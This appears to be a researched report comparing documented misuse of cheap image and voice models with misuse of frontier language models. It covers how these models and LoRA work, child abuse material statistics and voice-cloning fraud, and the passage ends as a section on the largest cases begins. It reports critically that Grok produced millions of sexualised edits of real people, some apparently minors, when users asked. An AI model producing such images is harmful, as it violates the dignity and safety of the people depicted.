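# Why cheap image and voice models have been misused more visibly than frontier language models

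## The models compared and the claim in question

Generative AI models are programs that produce new text, images, speech or video after training on large collections of existing material. A leading general-purpose system costs hundreds of millions of US dollars to develop from scratch, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Some widely used image and voice generators cost only thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars to train. Abusers have used these cheap models to make sexual images of people without their consent, and fraudsters have used copied voices to pose as relatives and company executives. The expensive language models have been misused too, but their misuse is harder to count. This contrast has raised a suspicion that most of the safety work went into the expensive language models even though the cheap image and voice models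 caused most of the harm.

### How each kind of model produces output

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. In training, developers add a known amount of random noise to a picture and have a neural network estimate that noise. They then adjust the network's parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that determine its output) to shrink the squared difference between the estimate and the noise added. After training on enough pictures, the network can start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, moved this process from pixels to a compressed version of the image, which cut the computation and made training feasible on limited hardware. A decoder turns the result back into pixels. The usual input is a written prompt. *Pre-trained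 Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Are Versatile Representation Learners for Control* (2024) describes how a language encoder in Stable Diffusion converts the prompt into numbers that steer the denoising. The input can also include a photograph. In inpainting, the user marks a region of a picture and the model fills in only that region.

Some of the cheap image models that have been misused are older than diffusion models. The face-swap program DeepFaceLab is a generative adversarial network, a design in which one network makes images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Puri (2026) points out in *Small models, big threats* that DeepNude, an app that produced fake nudes from photographs, ran on a variant of pix2pix, a lightweight model for turning one image into another.

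*Language-Codec* (2024) defines voice cloning as the synthesis of speech in the voice of someone absent from the training data, using only a brief recording. Microsoft's VALL-E, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, needs three seconds of the target's voice and the text to speak, converted into a sequence of speech sounds. A codec, a program that compresses audio, turns the recording into discrete codes. VALL-E predicts the codes that would follow if the same speaker went on to read the new text, and the codec's decoder converts them into sound. The copy can keep the emotion and room acoustics of the recording. Wang and colleagues trained the system on 60,000 hours of English speech, while earlier systems had used at most 600. In *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) describe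 a voice-cloning model of 886 million parameters that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Its developer, Zyphra, lets anyone download it.

A language model continues text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, assigns a probability to every token that might come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. Many current models also accept images and audio. Pre-training, the long first stage on text from across the internet, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, developers reward the answers that people prefer and penalise the others. They also use this method to train a model to refuse some requests. A frontier language model is one that works mainly with text and, when released, is among the most capable and most expensive to train.

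VALL-E is technically a language model, since it predicts audio codes much as a chatbot predicts words. So a "voice model" differs from a "language model" in its purpose, training data and cost rather than in its underlying mathematics.

### Access and adaptation

A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or an API, so the provider can filter requests and ban users. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, which anyone can download, run and alter. Bengio and colleagues stress that publishing the weights is irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies, and that it makes safeguards far easier to remove. Language models and image models are each released in both ways. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, for example, are language models with open weights, while the image generator Midjourney is hosted. A comparison of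 image models with language models can therefore become, unnoticed, a comparison of open models with hosted ones.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data to change what it produces. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-rays, and someone else might fine-tune an image generator on pornography. Whoever fine-tunes the model pays only for the further training.

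Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lowers that cost further. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), starts from the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. A network stores its parameters in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the adapted matrix is W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the user trains only 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many. Users typically adapt only some of the matrices, and LoRA can reduce the number of trained parameters across a whole model by a factor of about 10,000 with comparable accuracy, according to *S-LoRA* (2023). By then people had made hundreds of thousands of these add-ons for language and diffusion models.

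### What counts as misuse, and as documented harm

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as a scammer cloning a voice to obtain a bank transfer. If a chatbot misleads a patient with an invented medical fact, that is a malfunction, not misuse. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study by Google researchers, also excludes accidents and errors with no discernible actor behind them. But its definition is broader than the one used here because it includes actions that *may* cause harm and attacks on AI systems themselves. About 15 percent of the entries in its breakdown of goals are research demonstrations, so its count of misuse is not a count of victims.

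Documented harm is harm that somebody has recorded in a complaint, a court case, a survey, an investigation or an incident database. Forecast harm is harm that a model might enable. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), similarly separates "AI incidents", which are actual harms, from "AI hazards", which are potential dangers. A police report from someone whose face appears in a fake nude is evidence of documented harm, while a laboratory test suggesting that a model could help a novice make a weapon is evidence of forecast harm.

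The records are incomplete, and the gaps are probably not random. Marchal and colleagues warn that media reports miss covert operations and cases where the harm is less noticeable. Embarrassment keeps people and institutions from reporting fraud, as Bengio and colleagues observe, and systematic data on how common or severe these harms are remain scarce. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) charts an overall rise in media-reported incidents in the OECD's monitor up to August 2026, but a rise in reports can come from more harm, more press attention or both. Comparing media is also difficult because a fake image is itself evidence of misuse, while a scam email polished by a language model looks like any well-written email, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved.

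Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person, whether photographed or generated, that were made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexually explicit depictions of children, including those that AI generates or alters. In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) argue against merging the two categories, because whether an image of an adult is abusive depends on consent, which the image does not show, while consent is irrelevant for images of children. A nudify service is an app, site or bot that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude or sexual image. Ding and Suresh count about 200 of them. Users typically supply only a photograph, so there is no written prompt for a filter to check.

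### A short timeline

Fakes of this sort existed before generative AI, but they took skill to make or looked unconvincing. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) dates the change to 2022.

- From 2017: open-source face-swap tools circulate. DeepFaceLab, FaceSwap and later DeepNude supply the code for many nudify services.
- April 2022: OpenAI releases DALL-E 2, which makes near-photographic images from a text prompt, as a hosted model.
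- August 2022: Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion with open weights. A month later comes DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that can teach an image model one person's appearance from three to five pictures.
- November 2022: OpenAI opens ChatGPT, a hosted chat service built on a language model, to the public.
- Early 2023: voice cloning reaches consumers. Microsoft publishes VALL-E in January, and the cases that Marchal and colleagues collected include a voice company that tightened its rules after users of the forum 4chan imitated celebrities.
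- 2025: open-weight video models, above all Alibaba's Wan 2.x, become the main tools for sexual AI video. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026), a British charity that traces child abuse imagery, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos that year, against 13 in 2024.
- December 2025: users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, turn its photo-editing feature on pictures of real people to make sexualised images.

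By the end of that timeline, the two camps largely overlapped. OpenAI and Google each offer language models, image generators and video generators, and a single product such as ChatGPT handles text, pictures and sound. Harm done with the photo editor in a frontier company's chatbot is evidence about image generation, but not evidence against cheap models. A small open-weight language model that writes scam messages doesn't fit the contrast either, because it is cheap but is neither an image nor a voice model.

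### Three propositions

The suspicion about cheap models bundles together three statements that can be true or false separately:

1. Cheap image and voice models have caused more documented harm than frontier language models.
2. They did so at a far lower development cost.
3. Safety effort was aimed elsewhere.

The study by Marchal and colleagues gives a rough first indication of the amount of harm. They gathered 191 cases from media reports between January 2023 and March 2024 and noted the medium behind each tactic. Images appear 86 times, text 78, audio 51 and video 43. Images, audio and video therefore make up 70 percent of the entries, but text is close behind images. Images and video account for 22 of the 24 entries for non-consensual intimate imagery, and audio for half of the 56 for impersonation. Text is the most common medium when the aim is volume, such as flooding a site with articles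 or fake accounts. These figures measure how often a tactic reached the press and are not weighted by severity. They also leave out what the model cost, so an image from an expensive hosted product counts the same as one from a free download. Adding that information would be hard because, as Puri acknowledges, public reports of attacks rarely name the model.

The claim about cost depends on whether we count only the final training run, the research before it as well, or just the adaptation that turned a general model into an abusive one. Even if the figures are right, low cost may not be the reason for the harm. Kamachee and colleagues trace AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) mainly to a few models whose developers trained them on web data containing pornography, released the weights and added weak safeguards. A more expensive model trained and released in the same way might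 have been just as useful to abusers.

Puri, a researcher at the US policy institute RAND, comes closest to the statement about safety effort. He argues that protections designed for models with large computing needs leave serious gaps for small ones. He divides models by size, though, and counts any under 30 billion parameters as low-compute, including small language models. His main evidence is a forecast of what attackers could do, supplemented by a few documented cases. He simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modelled on historical cases, and estimated that ten older data-centre chips, available second-hand for thousands of dollars, would meet the computing needs of each campaign. His argument also leaves open whether the effort spent on frontier models was a mistake. Someone could accept all three propositions and still defend that effort by arguing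 that the harms it was meant to prevent would be rarer and far worse.

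## What is documented about sexual images made without consent

The claim about cheap models should be easiest to test with sexual images, because investigators can find and count them. Many have done so, but they count different things. Some count the images a model made, others count images or reports that surfaced online, and a few count people. Some pictures never leave the computer they were made on, and one person can appear in hundreds of pictures, so the number of victims can't be inferred from the number of images.

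### Grok on X

The largest episode on record took place on X, the social network that xAI owns. The company's chatbot, Grok, has a public account there. Users can reply to someone else's photo and ask Grok to change it, and Grok posts the result publicly. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, and two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

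To estimate how many were sexual, the reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models. One identified images containing women, and the other judged whether an image was sexual. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 percent of the posts, or about 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women, and called this estimate conservative.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, reached a higher figure. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days from 29 December, and used an AI tool to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 percent, counted as sexualised, which scales up to an estimated 3,002,712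 across the full set. The sample also included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to an estimated 23,338.

These totals look more exact than they are. The sample is large enough that sampling error in the 65 percent figure is less than one percentage point. But the estimate for children rests on only 101 pictures, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification mistakes add further uncertainty, and age is hard to judge from a picture.

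The definition of "sexualised" matters more than the sampling. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations and pictures showing sexual fluids. It also counted pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an ordinary beach photograph of an adult would qualify.

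The Center's figure of 3 million counts sexualised images made and published, not NCII or victims. The Center examined neither the prompts nor the original photographs. As The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* explains, it therefore could not tell whether Grok had edited a real photo or invented the person, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether the person shown had agreed. The figure would include an image of a woman who asked Grok to put her in a bikini, as well as an image of a woman who does not exist.

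The two estimates differ partly because the Times counted only images of women over nine days, while the Center counted images of men, women and children over 11 days. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, found a similar share using a different sample and classifier. It used Google's Gemini model to describe 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January, and 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing. The results for children agree less closely. Gemini classified 2 percent of the images as showing someone aged 18 or under, and a manual check of those found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing. As a share of the full sample, this is about a third of the Center's rate, though the dates and definitions differ.

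Bouchaud's report also contains the best available hint about consent. It covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, nearly all of them replies. In 97.5 percent of cases, the person mentioning Grok in a reply had not written the original post. Those mentions include questions as well as requests for pictures, so the figure isn't the share of images made without consent, but it is consistent with the complaints. In several of the cases Bouchaud describes, a teenager posted a picture of herself with a harmless request, and men then replied asking for sexual or degrading versions. Only 6 percent of the images showed a public figure whom Gemini could identify, which suggests most of the people depicted were ordinary users or minor influencers.

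Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, looked specifically for non-consensual images and estimated that about one a minute appeared in the stream it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The Center's estimate is equivalent to 190 sexualised images a minute. Copyleaks called its own number conservative and may not have seen everything Grok posted, so the ratio between the two estimates is not a reliable measure of the true rate of abuse. But anyone who quotes the 3 million as a count of non-consensual images is using the widest definition available.

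X first limited image creation to paying users, on 8 January according to the Times, or 9 January according to Engadget and The Independent. On 14 January it blocked edits that undress real people. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The block covered only X, and people could still make sexual images in private through Grok's separate app and website. Indicator reports that the IWF found people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still up.

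For comparison, the Times cites academic research on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok produced more files than that within days. But a sexually explicit video differs from a swimsuit edit, and nobody has a count of the people shown in Grok's images.

The Grok episode is strong evidence that image generation has produced abuse on a scale nobody has recorded for text, though the model was not cheap. Because xAI hosts Grok, it could switch the feature off, and it partly did so after two weeks.

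### Children: reports to the CyberTipline

US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it on their services. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. In January 2023, NCMEC began tracking reports that involve generative AI. It received 4,700 that year and 67,000 in 2024, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

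NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 1.5 million reports for 2025, while the organisation's page on generative AI gives "more than 400,000". The difference comes from Amazon AI Services, which filed more than 1.1 million reports after scanning data meant for training AI models. None of those reports contained information about an offender or victim that police could use. According to MediaPost, Amazon told Bloomberg that it scans training data, including data from the public web, in a "deliberately cautious" way to remove known abuse material. Amazon's reports are therefore evidence of what was in the training data, not of anybody misusing a model.

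NCMEC breaks the 2025 reports down as follows.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Suspected CSAM in Amazon's training data | more than 1.1 million |
| CSAM in other training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM with an uploaded file and a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a text prompt | more than 145,000 |
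| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what it was | more than 200,000 |

The three rows about users who made, held, altered or tried to make such material add up to about 182,000 reports. This is the best figure for misuse as defined here, though some of the unclear reports presumably belong in it too. The number of unclear reports is also unsettled. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published in March, put it at 133,000, but the categories add up to the 400,000 total only with the higher figure.

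The size of the increase since 2024 depends heavily on which total is used for 2025. Compared with the 67,000 reports of 2024, the 2025 figure is 22 times as high with Amazon included, six times as high without it, and less than three times as high if only the 182,000 are counted. Even the last comparison is loose, because NCMEC gives only a single total for 2024, which may also include unclear reports. In November 2026 the research institute Childlight drew headlines with a rise of more than 8,400 percent. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) reported the figure along with a warning that limited data obscure the full scale. The percentage matches the increase from 4,700 reports in 2023 to 400,000 in 2025, which excludes Amazon's scans but starts from the year NCMEC began counting.

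The number of reports also differs from the number of images or children involved. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that submitted the files had flagged just over 11,000, even though the reporting form has had an option for this since October 2023. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated material, and in many of those cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. The 275 is a minimum, because someone has to recognise or trace a child before NCMEC can count them. Some generated images show no real child, while others rework pictures of past abuse and so victimise a known victim again.

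CyberTipline reports also cover some kinds of AI use far better than others. A company that hosts a model can inspect what users upload and report it. OpenAI, for example, filed about 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as in the same period a year earlier, according to a Wired story cited by MediaPost. That increase could reflect more abuse, more users or better detection. When someone runs a downloaded image model at home, no provider monitors them, and their use is reported only if they upload a file to a platform that notices it. The CyberTipline data therefore probably undercount misuse of cheap open-weight models, and a large number of reports about a hosted product may partly reflect the company's diligence in finding and reporting abuse.

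Still, excluding Amazon's filings, reports with any link to AI made up only about 2 percent of the 21.3 million reports that NCMEC's CyberTipline received in 2025.

### Children: what analysts find online

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) look at images and videos that are already online and judge whether they are criminal under UK law, so the IWF's figures describe material in circulation. Its *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine' adding to 'dangerous' record levels* (2026) announced its best-known figure, a 26,362 percent rise in AI videos of child sexual abuse, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025 (at first reported as 3,440). The percentage is so large because AI video barely existed in 2024.

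The Internet Watch Foundation's combined total for AI images and videos rose far less, by 14 percent to 8,029 in 2025, according to its *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). That growth rate implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all stills. Since 4,586 of the 2025 items were stills, the number of stills must have fallen by about a third while the number of videos rose sharply. Either offenders moved to video as the tools improved, or analysts came across more of it, or both.

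Growth rates for the same period vary with what is counted, so a rate means little without its unit. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* counts reports rather than files. The Japan Times reported that in the first half of 2025 the number of web pages with AI material rose fivefold, from 42 to 210, while the number of videos on those pages rose from two to 1,286. One page can hold a single picture or hundreds of videos.

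The number of AI-generated still images rose in 2026 after falling the year before. The IWF identified 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. (The IWF's own annual data give a slightly higher 2025 figure of 4,586.) If the second half of 2026 resembles the first, the year's total will also be well above that of 2024.

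AI videos are also more extreme than the rest. In 2025 analysts put 65 percent of AI videos and 43 percent of other criminal videos in Category A, the most severe class in UK law, which covers rape and sexual torture. The IWF takes this as a sign that offenders use AI to create more violent material. The difference may also be partly because making such a video no longer requires access to a child.

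These numbers don't measure how many children were harmed. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) cautions in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that the same child may appear repeatedly in its data, and that some creators produce large sets of images of one child. Girls made up 97 percent of the cases in 2025. The IWF acted on 312,030 reports of child sexual abuse material that year, and its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) describes the AI share as relatively small, as it is in the CyberTipline data.

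### How many people have been targeted

Counts of the people affected rely on surveys or on people coming forward. Report Remove, a service run by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the helpline Childline, lets under-18s in the UK ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. Since 2025, children have been able to flag images they believe are fake. Reports with at least one such image numbered 397 in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that the imagery was criminal in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports.

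These numbers are small compared with the millions of Grok images, but each case involves a child who noticed an image, found the service and asked for help. However, "faked" depends on what the child believes and includes conventional photo editing as well as AI. The option was also new in 2025, so part of the rise may come from children learning that it exists.

Surveys reach people who never report anything. In a study published in 2024, Rebecca Umbach and colleagues questioned more than 16,000 adults in ten countries about fake or altered sexual images. Of those adults, 2.2 percent, or about 350 people, said someone had targeted them, and 1.8 percent admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share such images. They answered before the open video models and the Grok episode, so the share of people targeted may well be higher now.

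Rates among young people look higher. Thorn, a US nonprofit that works against child sexual exploitation, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in late 2024. One in 17 said they had been the direct victim of a deepfake nude, and one in eight knew someone who had been. The first figure rests on roughly 70 positive responses. It also isn't directly comparable with the 2.2 percent for adults, because the two surveys differ in country, year and wording as well as age.

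In 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy group, surveyed about 1,300 American high-school students. Fifteen percent knew of a sexually explicit deepfake of someone connected with their school. This is not the share of students who were victims, because hundreds of students can know about the same picture of one girl.

Taken at face value, even the lower survey rates imply far more victims than any hotline has recorded. A few percent of a country's teenagers is a very large number of people compared with a few hundred reports to Report Remove. Survey error will explain some of the difference, because a handful of careless or joking answers can distort a rate this low. But the error would have to be very large to explain all of it, so most victims probably never contact anyone who keeps a count.

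Like the hotline data, the surveys can rarely identify the model that produced an image. Respondents can report that a fake image of them exists, but they can rarely say whether a classmate used a phone app, a chatbot or a program on a home computer.

### What it does to victims

There is less evidence about how these images affect victims than about how common the images are, and much of the evidence on effects comes from organisations that support victims rather than from studies that follow them over time. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, the British children's charity that runs Childline, says that children who call the helpline about fake images are often frightened, ashamed and unsure where to turn. In Thorn's survey, 84 percent of the young people said that deepfake nudes harm the person shown, and emotional distress and damage to reputation were among their most common reasons. These answers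 show what young people in general expect rather than what the victims among them experienced.

A fake image can hurt in most of the ways a real one can, because classmates, employers or relatives may believe it, and because the person shown knows that others have looked at it. During the Grok episode, some women replied to the chatbot publicly and demanded that it delete pictures of them. "I didn't give you my permission," one wrote in a post that Conger and colleagues quote.

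The way an image leads to harm is clearest in extortion. In the usual form of sexual extortion, an offender persuades a teenager to send a nude picture and then threatens to share it unless the victim pays. An offender who can generate a fake picture can skip the first step. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a picture, as safety campaigns advise, and the offender made a fake one to use as blackmail.

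NCMEC received an average of 137 reports of financial sexual extortion a day in 2025, up 37 percent from the year before. It knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who died by suicide after this crime. Neither figure separates cases with generated images from those with real ones, so most of the deaths cannot be attributed to AI on this evidence. At least one death can be connected to AI. The parents of Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old in Kentucky, told CBS News that he died by suicide in February 2025 after someone demanded $3,000 to keep an AI-generated nude image of him private.

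Stop It Now, a British helpline for people worried about their own sexual behaviour towards children, told the IWF that the number of callers who spoke of using AI to view or create abuse images doubled in a year. Of those who had accessed AI images, 91 percent had also seen images of real children. This counts against the idea that AI images simply replace images of real children. But people who call a helpline are not typical offenders, and the figure doesn't show which kind of image they looked at first.

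### Prosecutions

Criminal cases are few compared with any of the numbers above, but they are the most carefully tested part of the record, and they sometimes identify the tool. In May 2024 US federal prosecutors charged a man in Wisconsin with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. That October a court in Bolton, England, sentenced a man to 18 years in prison for offences that included turning ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images, some of them to order. He had used commercial 3D-modelling software with an AI function. The Wisconsin charge involves the kind of cheap model this report covers. The Bolton case is a weaker example because the software did much of its work by older methods.

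Helen Rance of the National Crime Agency, which leads the UK's response to serious crime, said in March 2026 that UK police were arresting nearly 1,000 offenders a month and protecting more than 1,200 children. The Internet Watch Foundation published these figures beside its data on AI, but they cover all online child sexual abuse and don't show how many arrests involved AI imagery.

Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States also opened investigations after the Grok episode, but these concerned the images' legality and the platform that spread them, not the many thousands of users who requested them. Poor reporting makes it harder to pursue those users. In 2025, more than half of the CyberTipline reports from each of 12 companies, including xAI and Amazon AI Services, lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence had taken place. NCMEC noted significant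 improvements from xAI and Amazon in the first months of 2026.

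## What is documented about voice cloning and AI-assisted fraud

Fraud victims usually know how much money they lost, but seldom know whether software produced the voice or message that persuaded them to pay. Official figures on AI-assisted fraud are therefore a more reliable guide to the amount lost than to which kind of model, if any, was used.

### How the frauds work

In the distress call, or "grandparent scam", a caller who sounds like a son or granddaughter reports a crash or an arrest and begs for money immediately. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, described one to a US Senate panel in 2023, and Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) retells his account. A tearful caller, whom he took for his son, said that there had been a car accident involving a pregnant woman and that he was in jail. The callers told Schildhorn to wire money to a man who claimed to be his son's attorney.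 Schildhorn's real son phoned him before he paid.

In *Statement of Justin Brookman*, Brookman (2025) told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of the US nonprofit Consumer Reports that, before voice cloning, scammers who called people posing as a young relative could manage only a rough imitation. Now they can clone the relative's voice from a social media video. Brookman adds that the latest software swaps a voice or a face in real time, so a scammer can answer questions instead of playing a prepared clip.

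A second type of fraud targets companies. Someone posing as the boss asks an employee to transfer money urgently and often confidentially. Investigators classify this as business email compromise because it usually depends on a hacked or forged email account. A cloned voice can support the email or replace it.

In the third, fraudsters generate a video or audio recording of a celebrity or well-known executive recommending an investment, often in cryptocurrency. People who respond typically end up in a messaging group, where much of the persuading happens as supposed advisers show them fake profits and press them to invest more.

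### The FBI's first count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* is the first edition to count complaints related to AI, so its figures can't show a trend. The report covers online crime that the public reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Of about 1 million complaints in 2025, 22,364 were labeled as related to AI. Those complainants reported losing $893 million, about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses.

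The table gives the main categories of fraud, along with extortion. The percentages are calculated from the FBI's figures.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All losses of this type | AI-related share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
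| Technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance, including distress calls | 626 | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $122 million | 2.4% |
| All complaints, including other types | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

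The FBI puts the year's losses to distress calls, the best-known crime involving cloned voices, at just over $5 million, about 0.6 percent of the AI-related total. It describes voice cloning as the way these scams work but doesn't say that every caller used a clone. Even if every distress call and every AI-related business email case had involved a cloned voice, losses from the two together would be about $35 million, or 4 percent of the AI-related total.

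Investment scams account for 71 percent, and the FBI describes a mixture of tools in them. Scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations that look different to each target, a task for a language model. Investment clubs also use generated videos and voices of celebrities and executives. The FBI doesn't break down the $632 million by medium, and it probably couldn't, since one victim may have seen a fake video, heard a fake voice and then chatted with a program for weeks. So the largest sum in the record can't be attributed to either cheap voice models or language models.

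This looks quite different from press coverage, where audio accounted for half of the impersonation entries in the Google researchers' collection. A news story about a parent who hears a child crying for help is more striking than one about a scammer in a messaging group, even though the scammer may take far more money.

The figures also don't show that AI fraud falls mainly on older people. AARP's *$20.9 Billion Lost to Internet Crimes in 2025, Older Adults Hit Hardest* highlights the $352 million in AI-related losses among people aged 60 and over. That is 39 percent of all AI-related losses, close to the group's 37 percent share of all internet crime losses. The group filed 14 percent of the AI-related complaints, compared with 20 percent of all internet crime complaints.

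The complaint figures do not show that AI makes fraud more lucrative. AI-related complaints reported an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average, but they included a much larger share of investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI. Among investment scams alone, the gap is proportionally smaller, at about $145,000 compared with $119,000.

Financial losses also measure only part of the harm. Extortion is the second most common AI-related complaint but involves little money, and loss figures don't measure the fear it causes. In job fraud, applicants may disguise their voices in online interviews, and the FBI says they generally want access to a company's network rather than cash.

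Another problem with the AI table is that its crime types don't add up to its total. They should, because the FBI assigns each complaint exactly one type, but the full list adds up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million. That leaves nearly 8,900 complaints and $95 million unaccounted for, and the FBI's notes on its data do not explain the gap. Investment scams would still rank far ahead if the entire missing amount belonged to some other category, but the smaller figures are less precise than they look.

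### Errors in both directions

The FBI applies the AI label to any complaint that refers to artificial intelligence. The label therefore depends on what the victim noticed or believed and chose to write down, and doesn't require anyone to examine a recording.

This could make the count too low. A victim who never suspects a clone won't mention one, and a 2025 listening experiment found that people are bad at recognising cloned voices. Many victims also report nothing. The FBI thinks the count is low, and argues that the gap between the $632 million in AI-related investment losses and the more than $8 billion in total investment losses shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap doesn't show this, because it would also exist if most investment scammers didn't use AI, as none did a few years ago.

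The count could also be too high. A frightened parent who has read about voice cloning may blame it when the caller was a stranger sobbing on a bad line. The definition is loose enough to include a complaint about a fake fund that advertised AI-powered trading, even if a person wrote every message.

A case in New Hampshire shows how hard it is to tell whether scammers used a cloned voice. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), describes it in letters to voice-cloning companies from April 2026. A New York man went to prison in 2025 for his part in a scheme that took about $20,000 from three families. One victim said the caller had "my son's voice full of terror". The fraud is established, but Hassan's evidence for the cloning is the victims' accounts, which may well be right. In 2024, police in the state also investigated dozens of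 calls in which criminals allegedly used AI to sound like relatives or police officers. At least two residents believed the callers, and one paid $5,000.

There is little research on how often audio scams involve AI, according to an NBC News story carried by NBC Miami. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, by Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), is the broadest attempt to catalogue the harm from voice clones. It combines 569 recorded incidents with 1,067 reports from people in the United States and 2,221 Reddit discussions, and sorts the results into 82 specific risks. Because it aims to classify risks, including ones that people only anticipate, its numbers don't measure how often people are victimised.

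Larger totals often appear next to warnings about voice cloning and are easy to misread as measures of AI fraud. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer-protection agency, received more than 1 million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, but these figures cover all imposter scams, with or without AI. Reports of scammers posing as government bodies rose 40 percent, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls, which don't require voice cloning. The FTC's figures also can't simply be added to the FBI's because the two datasets overlap, as AARP points out.

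Hassan's letters also cite a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that generative AI could enable up to $40 billion a year in US fraud losses by 2027. That is about 45 times what the FBI recorded for 2025. Underreporting could explain some of the difference, but Deloitte's figure is a forecast rather than documented harm.

### The largest cases

A few companies have lost more to a single impersonation than all the recorded victims of distress calls lost in a year. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) surveys published reports and lists the best-known cases, and Hassan's letters cover two of them.

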